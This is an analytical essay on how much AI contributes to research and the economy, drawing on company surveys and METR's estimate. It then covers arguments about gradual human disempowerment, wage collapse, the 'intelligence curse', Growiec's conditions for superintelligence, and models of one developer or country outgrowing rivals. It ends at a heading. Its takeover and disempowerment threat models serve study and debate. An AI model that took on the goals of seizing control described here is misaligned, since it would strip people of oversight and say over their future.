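About half of the respondents to the OpenAI survey expected AI to let them make an important discovery three to six years sooner, if it would take ten years without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) stresses that the answers are expectations, not observed acceleration. If every step of the research ran 1.9 times as fast, the discovery would take about five and a quarter years, a saving of nearly five. Many respondents therefore seem to expect whole discoveries to speed up about as much as their own tasks already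 have. This implies that they expect bottleneck tasks to cause little delay, unless they also expect AI to improve a great deal in the meantime.

### Who has the ideas

OpenAI reports that 68 per cent of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. Scientists were included in that figure if they sent at least three such messages, and the average participant sent about 320 research messages. The figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that only a few per cent of sessions are about ideas.

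In about 35 per cent of the messages about ideas, the scientist asked for help with a specific problem. In 36 per cent, the scientist asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea, and in 23 per cent, to propose a question. Scientists were therefore about three times as likely to supply the starting point as to ask for one. Nobody yet knows how many of ChatGPT's suggestions end up in published papers, a question Liao calls important.

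In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations in quantitative science. Claude found similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with specialists to steer the project towards questions that their fields cared about. The specialists may have done very little of the work, but without them much of the output would have correctly answered questions that nobody was asking.

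A second worry is that AI may lead everyone to similar questions. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, told *Nature* that scientists who use AI for ideas may crowd into the same popular topics. The best evidence comes from published papers, which are not limited to one company's users. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. It found that AI tools increased individual scientists' impact but narrowed the range of science as a whole.

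Those papers appeared before today's agents, so the pattern may have changed, but scientists in Google's 2026 survey also reported a tilt towards safer questions. If the pattern persists, adding up individual gains will overstate the gain to civilisation. For example, if two groups use AI to reach the same result twice as fast, both become more productive, but everyone else gets only one result.

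In September 2026 Anthropic announced that 950 AI agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. One objection to crediting the agents is that discoveries belong to collaborations and tools. The number of agents indicates how much effort went into the work, but we can't infer from it how much later the discovery would have come without them, or whether they could have made it without the measurements and methods that biologists had built up over decades.

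However, the objection applies equally to human discoverers. Biologists also depend on instruments, shared databases and earlier work, and nobody concludes from this that they contribute nothing. The objection is a good reason to refuse the agents sole credit, and it is consistent with the example in *Gaming the Future* of a pencil that no single person could make. But it doesn't show how much the agents contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the result with what the same laboratory, data and staff would have achieved without the agents.

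### More hypotheses than scientists can test

The three studies are most relevant to what happens after AI speeds up some steps of research. About 44 per cent of the scientists in Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

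Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test all ten. AI then doubles the hypotheses to 20 a month, but better planning raises the tests only to 11. After a year, the laboratory has tested 132 hypotheses instead of 120 and has 108 waiting. Its productivity has doubled if measured by hypotheses, but has risen only 10 per cent if measured by finished tests.

A longer list is still useful if the laboratory can tell which hypotheses are the most promising. If their chances of being right range evenly from 0 to 20 per cent, ten tests a month without AI would confirm one hypothesis on average. Testing 11 picked at random from the longer list would confirm 1.1, while testing the best 11 would confirm about 1.6 if the laboratory could rank the hypotheses perfectly. Most of the possible gain comes from choosing well. Claude Opus 5.5's skill at choosing experiments in AI research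 suggests that AI could also help laboratories choose, though a biologist's choices depend on materials, animals and past measurements that may be hard to describe in a prompt.

Laboratory steps will be harder to speed up. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation still works for only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and becomes much harder when animals are involved. Automated laboratories are also expensive. Simulations could replace some experiments, but the data needed to train them are hard to get. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports Codreanu's view that the tasks AI may still do poorly continue to hold back discovery.

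Checking AI's output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. A quarter is an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours a week. In OpenAI's survey, about 45 per cent of scientists said that the need to check or correct answers limited AI's value to them. The messages are consistent with this, since scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, more often when a request needed more expertise.

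More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had also used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. AI could relieve overworked reviewers, but it will catch fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the author's AI.

The companies sell these systems and have no obvious reason to exaggerate their customers' difficulties, so their findings about backlogs and checking are more believable than their findings about speed. But the backlog figures come from scientists' impressions, and a backlog can grow because ideas have become easier to find, because money for experiments has run out, or both.

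### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have more detailed records of their own researchers, who work mostly on computers. In November, OpenAI published figures on the tasks its researchers handed to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the percentage that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
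|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success depended heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

The mix of tasks has changed since March, so part of the improvement may come from what researchers chose to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the average success rate rises from about 30 to 52 per cent, even though the agents haven't improved. Agents certainly did improve in 2026, but the average can't show by how much. Learning what to delegate also benefits the company, though part of the credit goes to the people who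 learned it.

Measured by running time, AI agents already do more work than people in OpenAI's research organisation. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, reported that before June, agents' total running time was less than people's working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In October they averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, about 85 per cent of the combined hours. But an agent that monitors a training run overnight adds a full workday to this total, however little it has to do.

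A survey of 101 OpenAI staff gives a rough estimate of how much agents add to a team's output. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth ten without them. If output is proportional to headcount, removing the agents would reduce output by 40 per cent, much less than the agents' 85 per cent share of the hours.

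Removing the people would probably do much more harm. According to OpenAI's September report, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. In the six months before the report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning also made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence, because a decision can take one sentence while the program that carries it out takes thousands of lines.

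People's lead in ideas may not last. OpenAI's interviewees complained about agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage would continue. Agents have already replaced some of the help that researchers got from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down, but fewer people came during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

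Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with tasks weighted by the time people would need to do them. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness because models tend to favour their own work.

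Evidence about results is scarcer. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If AI explained all of it, progress without AI would be about 47 per cent slower. This estimate comes closer than any other in these records to measuring how much AI adds, but it didn't come from a controlled experiment. Anthropic had also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

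### Software and ordinary firms

Outside research, AI agents have spread most visibly in software. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. People who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys, regular use of coding agents rose from 20 per cent in March 2026 to 40 per cent in October.

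None of these figures measures the share of software that AI writes. A project can count as having agent activity whether an agent corrected one comment or wrote the whole thing. Counting lines would be more direct, but it would give an agent more credit for writing long-winded code than for replacing 1,000 lines with 100 better ones. AI's share of the world's code is therefore much less certain than the spread of coding agents, and its share of the code's usefulness is even less certain.

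Ordinary firms have adopted AI more slowly. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), compared with more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's survey from the third quarter of 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 16 per cent of American employees said they used AI daily at work, while nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey did.

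Many firms have also bought AI without changing much else. *The Claude Science product guide* (Anthropic, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 78 per cent of leaders in drug and medical technology companies expected AI to be central to major change that year, but only 14 per cent said they had fully built AI tools into daily work.

AI has affected profits less than its wide use might suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. However, real gains may not show up in profits, because competing firms may pass their savings on to customers. A flat profit figure therefore does not show whether AI has contributed a lot or hardly anything.

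### How quickly organisations can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an explanation for slow results. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities, though they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

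The Swedish breast screening trial shows what such change involves. Radiologists' workload fell because the trial's designers introduced a new rule for how many people should read each image. A hospital that installed the same software and still had two radiologists read every image might find more cancers but would save little time. Research laboratories face a similar choice when they have more hypotheses than they can test. They can buy more AI to produce hypotheses, or move money and staff into experiments.

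OpenAI's records are evidence that organisations don't always change slowly. Its researchers made modest use of agents at the start of 2026, but by autumn more than two-thirds averaged daily peaks of at least four running at once. The median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, about four times as much as in mid-August. Few firms have OpenAI's technical staff or access to computing, but a new company built around agents can compete for an old one's customers without persuading it to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for hospitals, courts and government offices, which new competitors cannot easily replace, than for software companies.

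It is also difficult to tell whether slow organisations or unreliable AI is the main obstacle for firms. A firm that holds back because an agent's reports still contain invented footnotes is making a sensible decision, and it might reverse that decision within weeks of getting a more reliable model. If reliability is the main obstacle, firms of all kinds should start to gain soon after better models appear. If organisation is the main obstacle, firms with access to the same models should get very different results, and the gap should persist from one model to the next. A single percentage for all companies cannot distinguish these cases, but surveys that follow the same firms through several generations of AI could.

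## Arguments over whether a larger AI share is good for people

If AI comes to contribute more than people do, civilisation might solve more problems in total while most people receive few of the benefits, or people might live well but lose their say over which problems anyone works on. Public arguments often fail to separate how much is solved, who benefits and who decides. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They paired optimistic conclusions about jobs with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and found that only 37 per cent of the 2,358 pairs contradicted each other, so both speakers could be right in the rest.

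They compare, for example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expected AI to eliminate jobs. The two men disagreed about whether the gains would go to a few people, whether the losses would correct themselves without government action, and whether the change was worth the instability. Evidence alone can't settle that last question.

### The case for more intelligence

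The favourable argument in *Gaming the Future* is that more intelligence of any kind would let civilisation solve more of the problems it can't yet solve. Foresight Institute warns that without this, civilisation has "no long-term future". Machines would also remove a bottleneck, since production now depends on how much people can do. The argument also relies on voluntary cooperation, in which each party gains by its own standards. An AI that wants more resources would then have to offer something in exchange, so people wouldn't first need to agree on what its goals should be.

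This works only if people keep something that others want, along with the rights to withhold it or sell it. The authors recognise this difficulty. They suggest that people might have more to contribute if they strengthen themselves with AI and biotechnology, or that AIs might value people for being different, as people value animals. The comparison with animals is not encouraging. The authors blame the atrocities that people commit against animals on a lack of voluntary arrangements between species, but animals such as cows could never have enforced such arrangements.

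Voluntary deals can harm people outside them, as happens when a factory pollutes. When a landlord ends a lease and rents the building to a computing company, the landlord and the company gain, but the tenant has to find somewhere more expensive.

### Trading with a partner who is better at everything

The authors' main reason for hope is comparative advantage, the principle that parties gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least other output. Suppose that in one hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 20 meals, and a person can produce one design or two meals. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up five designs for every meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. If a meal trades for more than half a design and less than five, both gain when the person cooks and exchanges meals for the AI's designs.

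Suppose the person and the AI each work for ten hours, and a meal sells for two designs. Without trade, the person splits the day evenly between cooking and designing, and the AI spends one hour cooking the 20 meals its owner needs. With trade, the person cooks all day and sells ten meals to the AI's owner. The AI cooks the other ten in half an hour and uses the half hour it saves to make more designs.

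| | Person ends up with | AI's owner ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 5 designs, 10 meals | 900 designs, 20 meals |
| With trade | 20 designs, 10 meals | 930 designs, 20 meals |

The person in this example may not earn enough to live on. The AI can cook two meals in six minutes, so nobody will pay a person more for an hour of cooking than six minutes of the AI's time costs. If an hour of AI time costs $100, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If cheaper chips bring the cost down to $1, the limit falls to ten cents, even though the principle of comparative advantage still holds. Restrepo reaches the same result for a whole economy, where wages converge to the value of the computing needed to replace the work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment, though in far smaller numbers than before the car.

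The principle does imply that trading is at least as good as being self-sufficient. Someone with a field could turn down a wage of ten cents an hour and grow food instead. But the land and energy that support a person may earn more when used for computing. Suppose a family can pay $5,000 a year for a field that feeds it, and a data-centre company offers $50,000. A family that owns the field can rent it out and buy food with plenty to spare, but a tenant family has to leave and then has neither land nor a useful wage.

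### Wages below the cost of living

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, turns this into an argument about the whole economy. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including tasks that don't exist yet, and treats it as an enormous increase in the labour supply. In this model, output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

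Here A is technology, L is labour from people and AGIs together, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land, which stands for everything that investment can't increase. The wage is what one more worker adds to output.

The effect on wages depends on what else grows. With a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, wages fall to a hundredth of their old level if AGIs multiply the labour supply by 100,000 and nothing else changes. If capital grows by the same factor, wages fall only to about a third of their old level, and technology a little over three times as productive would restore them.

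Barnett thinks the first case is plausible in the short run, because the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railway network that fast. But AGIs would also help to build factories and invent things, which could keep wages up for many years. In the long run Barnett expects invention to slow down, because even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy pull wages down.

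Farming societies had a floor under wages because when pay dropped too low to buy enough food, some people died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. AGIs that need less energy than a human body could keep working for pay on which a person would starve. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

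These guesses don't follow from the equation. With the exponents above, scarce land would cut wages by 99% only after labour and capital had both grown 10²⁰-fold with no improvement in technology. Land could matter much sooner if its share of costs rose as it became scarcer, which this type of equation rules out. Over 20 years, however, the greater danger to wages is a shortage of factories and equipment.

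The economist Philip Trammell found that full automation lowers wages only if extra workers get in one another's way, as they do when land is fixed, and machines are a nearly perfect substitute for people. A robot that can do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity is not enough, because a kilowatt-hour that can do a day's work becomes very valuable, and the owners of power stations grow rich without the worker losing anything. Trammell notes that natural resources take only a small share of income today, so this crowding looks weak for now.

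But Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without any shortage of land. Investors can put money into tools that help people work or into machines that work alone. If the machines improve much faster, investors move their money into them, and people are left with fewer and worse tools. When Barnett replied that the two analyses were consistent, Trammell said this movement of capital might make Trammell the more pessimistic of the two.

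### Income without wages

Barnett says at the end of the 2025 essay that low wages need not mean poverty. This is also the main argument of *Life after work*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who work at Mechanize, a company that wants full automation as soon as possible. They expect wages to collapse while people become far richer through investments, property and government payments.

One of their comparisons is with child labour. Families used to need their children's earnings, but as machines made them richer, they sent their children to school, and governments banned most of the work. Another is with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce but only citizens can claim most benefits. The minimum pension is over $5,700 a month, and citizens can retire at 50. AI could put all of humanity in the citizens' position. They calculate that if American output and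 tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

Qatar's citizens live well from work done mostly by non-citizens, who have little say. Unlike those workers, the citizens have a claim on the state, and full automation would help people who have such a claim. Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider this risk small in rich democracies, where public social spending has grown from under 10 per cent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. The risk is harder to dismiss elsewhere, because a voter in Malawi, for example, can't vote for a tax on a Californian company.

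Trammell adds a reason to expect more redistribution. High taxes on productive people discourage them from working, but robots don't work less when governments tax their output. Governments could therefore redistribute far more without reducing total output. They might not want to, however. The past growth of welfare spending doesn't show that they would, because it happened while states still needed healthy, educated workers.

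### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine that need in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to people losing influence by steps, as institutions stop needing human work, without anyone suddenly seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't run without people, which limits how badly they can treat people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without human workers. It also supports the first, since a strike can only work if the employer needs the strikers.

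American households account for about 70 per cent of spending, and labour has received about 60 per cent of income for over a century. Companies grow, ship and brew coffee for people because people have wages to spend. If those wages disappear, companies will produce for other buyers instead, and they could sell energy, chips and land to one another and to governments. Anton Korinek's talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes an economy that could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

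Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that states' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials pushed rulers to share power. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force would not need recruits from the population it polices, and it might prevent the crowd from gathering.

Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read material for one another, an idea can spread without benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

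The three systems could in principle correct one another, but Kulveit and colleagues think that these corrections often move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people depend on the government for food, while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. The economic problem is then solved only as long as the state stays friendly. Each company and ministry hands over a little more to AI because its rivals do, so none of this requires an AI to disobey or plot.

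They separate two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and shelter in a booming economy. The argument for the first is much stronger. The second also requires that nobody with resources is willing to spend a tiny part of them on keeping people alive, or that those who are willing have lost control as well.

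Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms but don't estimate how fast they would work. The process had not visibly begun when they wrote, judging by labour's share of income, their simplest measure. They propose tracking AI's share of output separately from ordinary capital's, and tracking the fraction of large companies' main decisions that AI makes. Both would give earlier warning than wages, which may rise for years before they fall.

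### The intelligence curse

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can live off oil instead of their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money and because people can threaten their hold on power. When AI brings in the money, the first reason disappears. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers would have less reason to fund schools. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the essay behind the series, stresses that besides the problem of inequality, those who already hold power would become harder to displace.

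Oil states have treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine use, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to provide public services to win support.

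The comparison weakens the claim that income from resources decides how a state treats its people. But it is little comfort if fear of revolt made the difference. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make uprisings much less threatening.

Norway is the hopeful case. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and the country was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI follows this pattern, the institutions a country has when automation arrives will matter a great deal. But the comparison is limited, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, Norway still needs its nurses, engineers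 and soldiers, and no country has yet had a government that needs almost none of its people.

### Ownership, votes and AI representatives

A common reply to these arguments is that people will still own assets. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of the case unconvincing for this reason. He argues that wages may end, but some people will own assets that bring in large incomes and will have no reason to let their companies stop serving them. This is a good answer to the fear that humanity as a whole will lose control while its AI systems do as they are told, but it is less reassuring for anyone outside the small group of owners.

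Small investors could also grow richer while losing influence. Suppose most of the economy's wealth grows by 30 per cent a year because its owners reinvest everything. A household earns the same return but spends half of it. After 20 years the household is 16 times as rich, but its share of all wealth has fallen by more than 90 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landowners of the industrial revolution, who started with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to manufacturers.

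Votes don't shrink like this, so they protect people with few assets better. Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich have less political influence than most people think, since otherwise they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. People may also resist much earlier than they do in theories of gradual decline. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest and political organisation. People act on what they expect. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can empty it in a day, the belief that AI will soon make workers powerless could start a mass movement while they still have power.

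Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to drift into powerlessness without resisting, but this doesn't show that they would win. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that companies will use their growing wealth to weaken resistance. Timing therefore matters a lot. A general strike would be a serious threat while AI does half of the work, but a much weaker one once it does nearly all of it.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests and can keep pace with automated institutions. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell its user which clause would cut her pension. But if she can afford only one delegate and the ministry runs ten thousand better ones, she may still lose the argument. Good advice helps people use the power they have but can't replace a vote, an asset or a skill that somebody needs, so it will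 help most if they get it early.

Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful, so they want developers to favour technology that makes workers more valuable over technology that replaces them. They also want to prevent any single company or government from monopolising AGI. They consider the hope that AI will make large-scale cooperation much easier, but expect AI to replace workers before that happens. The weakness of their plan is that a company that can replace its workers cheaply has little reason to buy technology that makes them more valuable.

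### Growiec's conditions for a good future

In January 2026, the economist Jakub Growiec set a more demanding standard. He concluded that the only good future with a superintelligence able to outthink whole societies is one in which it pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced this term in 2004. It roughly means what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would agree.

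Growiec thinks that this volition exists but that nobody can know it fully, partly because nobody knows what future technology will make possible. The superintelligence would therefore have to keep improving its understanding of what people want, adapt it to new circumstances, and never put its own control first. He says nobody knows how to build such a system. *Gaming the Future* avoids this requirement by relying on voluntary trade. Trade protects people from an AI with the wrong goals only if the AI can't take what it wants by other means.

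He also argues that people generally try to maximise control over their surroundings, and infers that humanity must want control over its own future. Even a peaceful and generous takeover might then be a bad outcome. The inference is open to doubt, because people often gladly hand control to surgeons and pilots. But they can usually choose another surgeon, and they may care more about being able to take control back than about having it.

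Growiec thinks AI serves people as long as it adds to the value of their work, obeys them and can't improve itself. He would stop developing AI before any of these conditions failed, until someone could prove that a more capable system shared humanity's goals. But he doesn't expect such a halt to succeed, because people will recognise that a condition has failed only after the fact. That may be too pessimistic, at least about the first condition. AI will probably replace people in some tasks long before others, and falling pay in the first occupations affected would give some warning, though perhaps not much time.

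### Solutions that nobody understands

People could also lose something when AI gives them exactly the solutions they asked for. The Fields medallists' worry about losing understanding applies well beyond mathematics. An answer from a machine is a poor substitute for someone who enjoys working things out, but a patient still benefits from a cure that nobody can explain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully know how they work.

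People need to understand laws and economic policies in order to obey them, challenge them or vote against them, whereas a patient can tell whether an anaesthetic worked without knowing how it works. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might draft rules that citizens can't follow without asking another AI, and suggest requiring that AI's work in law, public institutions and science stay understandable to people. The requirement would slow this work down, and competitors who ignored it would gain an advantage. It would probably still be worthwhile for a criminal code, but much less so for the layout of a computer chip.

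Nobody has ever understood the whole of civilisation, as the pencil story in *Gaming the Future* illustrates, but somebody understood each step, and others could question that person. If an AI both handles a step and explains it, people have no independent way to tell whether the explanation is good or merely convincing. They need other people to check it, or AI systems that don't share the first AI's mistakes.

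### Who chooses the problems

Suppose the world now puts 100 units of effort into solving problems, and ordinary people's spending and votes direct 70 of them. AI then raises the total to 1,000, while the people's share falls from 70 to 10 per cent. They now direct 100 units and get more of their problems solved than before. If their share falls to 5 per cent instead, they direct only 50 units and are worse off, even though their civilisation solves ten times as many problems.

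The favourable argument is mostly about the total of 1,000 units. Barnett and colleagues also argue that people's share will be large enough to live on very well. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about the other 900 units, because whoever directs them could change tax laws, buy land or persuade voters, and so reduce people's share further. People who direct 100 units can live better than anyone does today, but they can't count on keeping those units unless they also have some power over how others use the rest.

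## Models of whether many powers can hold one another in check

People can keep their share in directing the world's problem-solving only if nobody is strong enough to take it. The usual protection is a balance of power, in which the others can stop any would-be dominator by acting together. Models can show how big a lead would upset that balance, and whether people would be safe if it held. Most of their inputs are guesses, so they are more useful for showing what the outcome depends on than for predicting it.

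### A lead measured in doublings

Suppose one developer leads several equal rivals by a fixed time, the lag, so that each rival can do today what the leader could do one lag ago. If everyone's capability doubles at the same regular interval, the leader's advantage over each rival is

2^(lag / doubling time)

because the exponent is the number of times the leader has doubled since it stood where its rivals stand now. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four months, the advantage is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Three rivals have a combined capability of 3, so together they slightly outweigh the leader.

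| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Equal rivals needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 3 |
| 2 months | 8 | 9 |
| 1 month | 64 | 65 |

These ratios stay fixed while growth is steady. After another year at a four-month doubling time, the leader and each rival are eight times as capable as before.

How far a six-month lag puts someone behind depends on how fast the thing being measured doubles. In *TasteVal*, AI's efficiency at choosing experiments doubled about every three months, so a six-month lag means a fourfold gap in that skill. National economies have doubled roughly every 30 years, so a country six months behind in output trails by just over 1 per cent. A company could therefore be far ahead in research skill while owning a tiny share of the world's factories.

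Adding up the rivals' strength also makes more sense for some kinds of strength than for others. Armies and data centres can be added together, but three chess programs that each lose to a stronger one usually won't beat it by voting on moves. If the leader's advantage lies in ideas that nobody else can come up with, a coalition with more total computing power may still lose.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

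Growth may not stay steady. If full automation lets output pay for ever more machine workers, the doubling time itself shrinks. Tom Davidson works through the consequences in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), leaving aside whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader. A country whose growth rate rises in proportion to its output follows the equation

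Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Let k be 0.1, with time in years, and let the leader start with twice the follower's output.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

The follower stays exactly five years behind but falls further behind in relative terms, because those five years contain more and more doublings. The equation gives the leader infinite output after five years, so it can describe growth only until some limit takes over. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth nearly this much.

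Trade changes which economy counts as the biggest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like a single economy three times the size of the US economy, and their bloc outgrows the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Accelerating growth therefore favours a coalition over the leader only if the coalition forms early. Suppose the leader has an economy of size 2.8 and three rivals have economies of size 1 each. If the rivals merge their economies at once, their combined 3 grows slightly faster than the leader's 2.8 and eventually leaves it far behind. If they wait a year, with k at 0.1, the leader reaches 3.9 while they reach only 3.3 in total, and merging no longer lets them catch up.

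Davidson thinks the leading country in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. America and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would be costly, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if doing so cut every country's output to a third, their shares would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in under two years.

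Davidson is most troubled by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. They can take machines apart, steal designs or train their models on the leader's outputs. American companies would also want to sell to them. An American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

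A commenter on a copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying happen at a human pace and can't keep up with an economy that advances 100 times as fast as normal. This is a good point about human spies and engineers, but it is weaker if the followers have AI systems that can do the copying.

A bloc that shuts out the rest also sets a precedent for shutting out some of its own members. Suppose 100 people each control 1 per cent of output, and 51 of them trade only with one another until the other 49 no longer matter. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first 51, though a shared ideology might reassure them. Within a single country, the government could also forbid the split.

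A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, and would then stay ahead even after everyone else had copied its technology.

A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company needs nine doublings to overtake everyone else, since 2⁹ is 512. If rivals will catch up in nine months, its factories have to double every month. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would give governments most of a decade to intervene, but now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

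### Failed coalitions and early attacks

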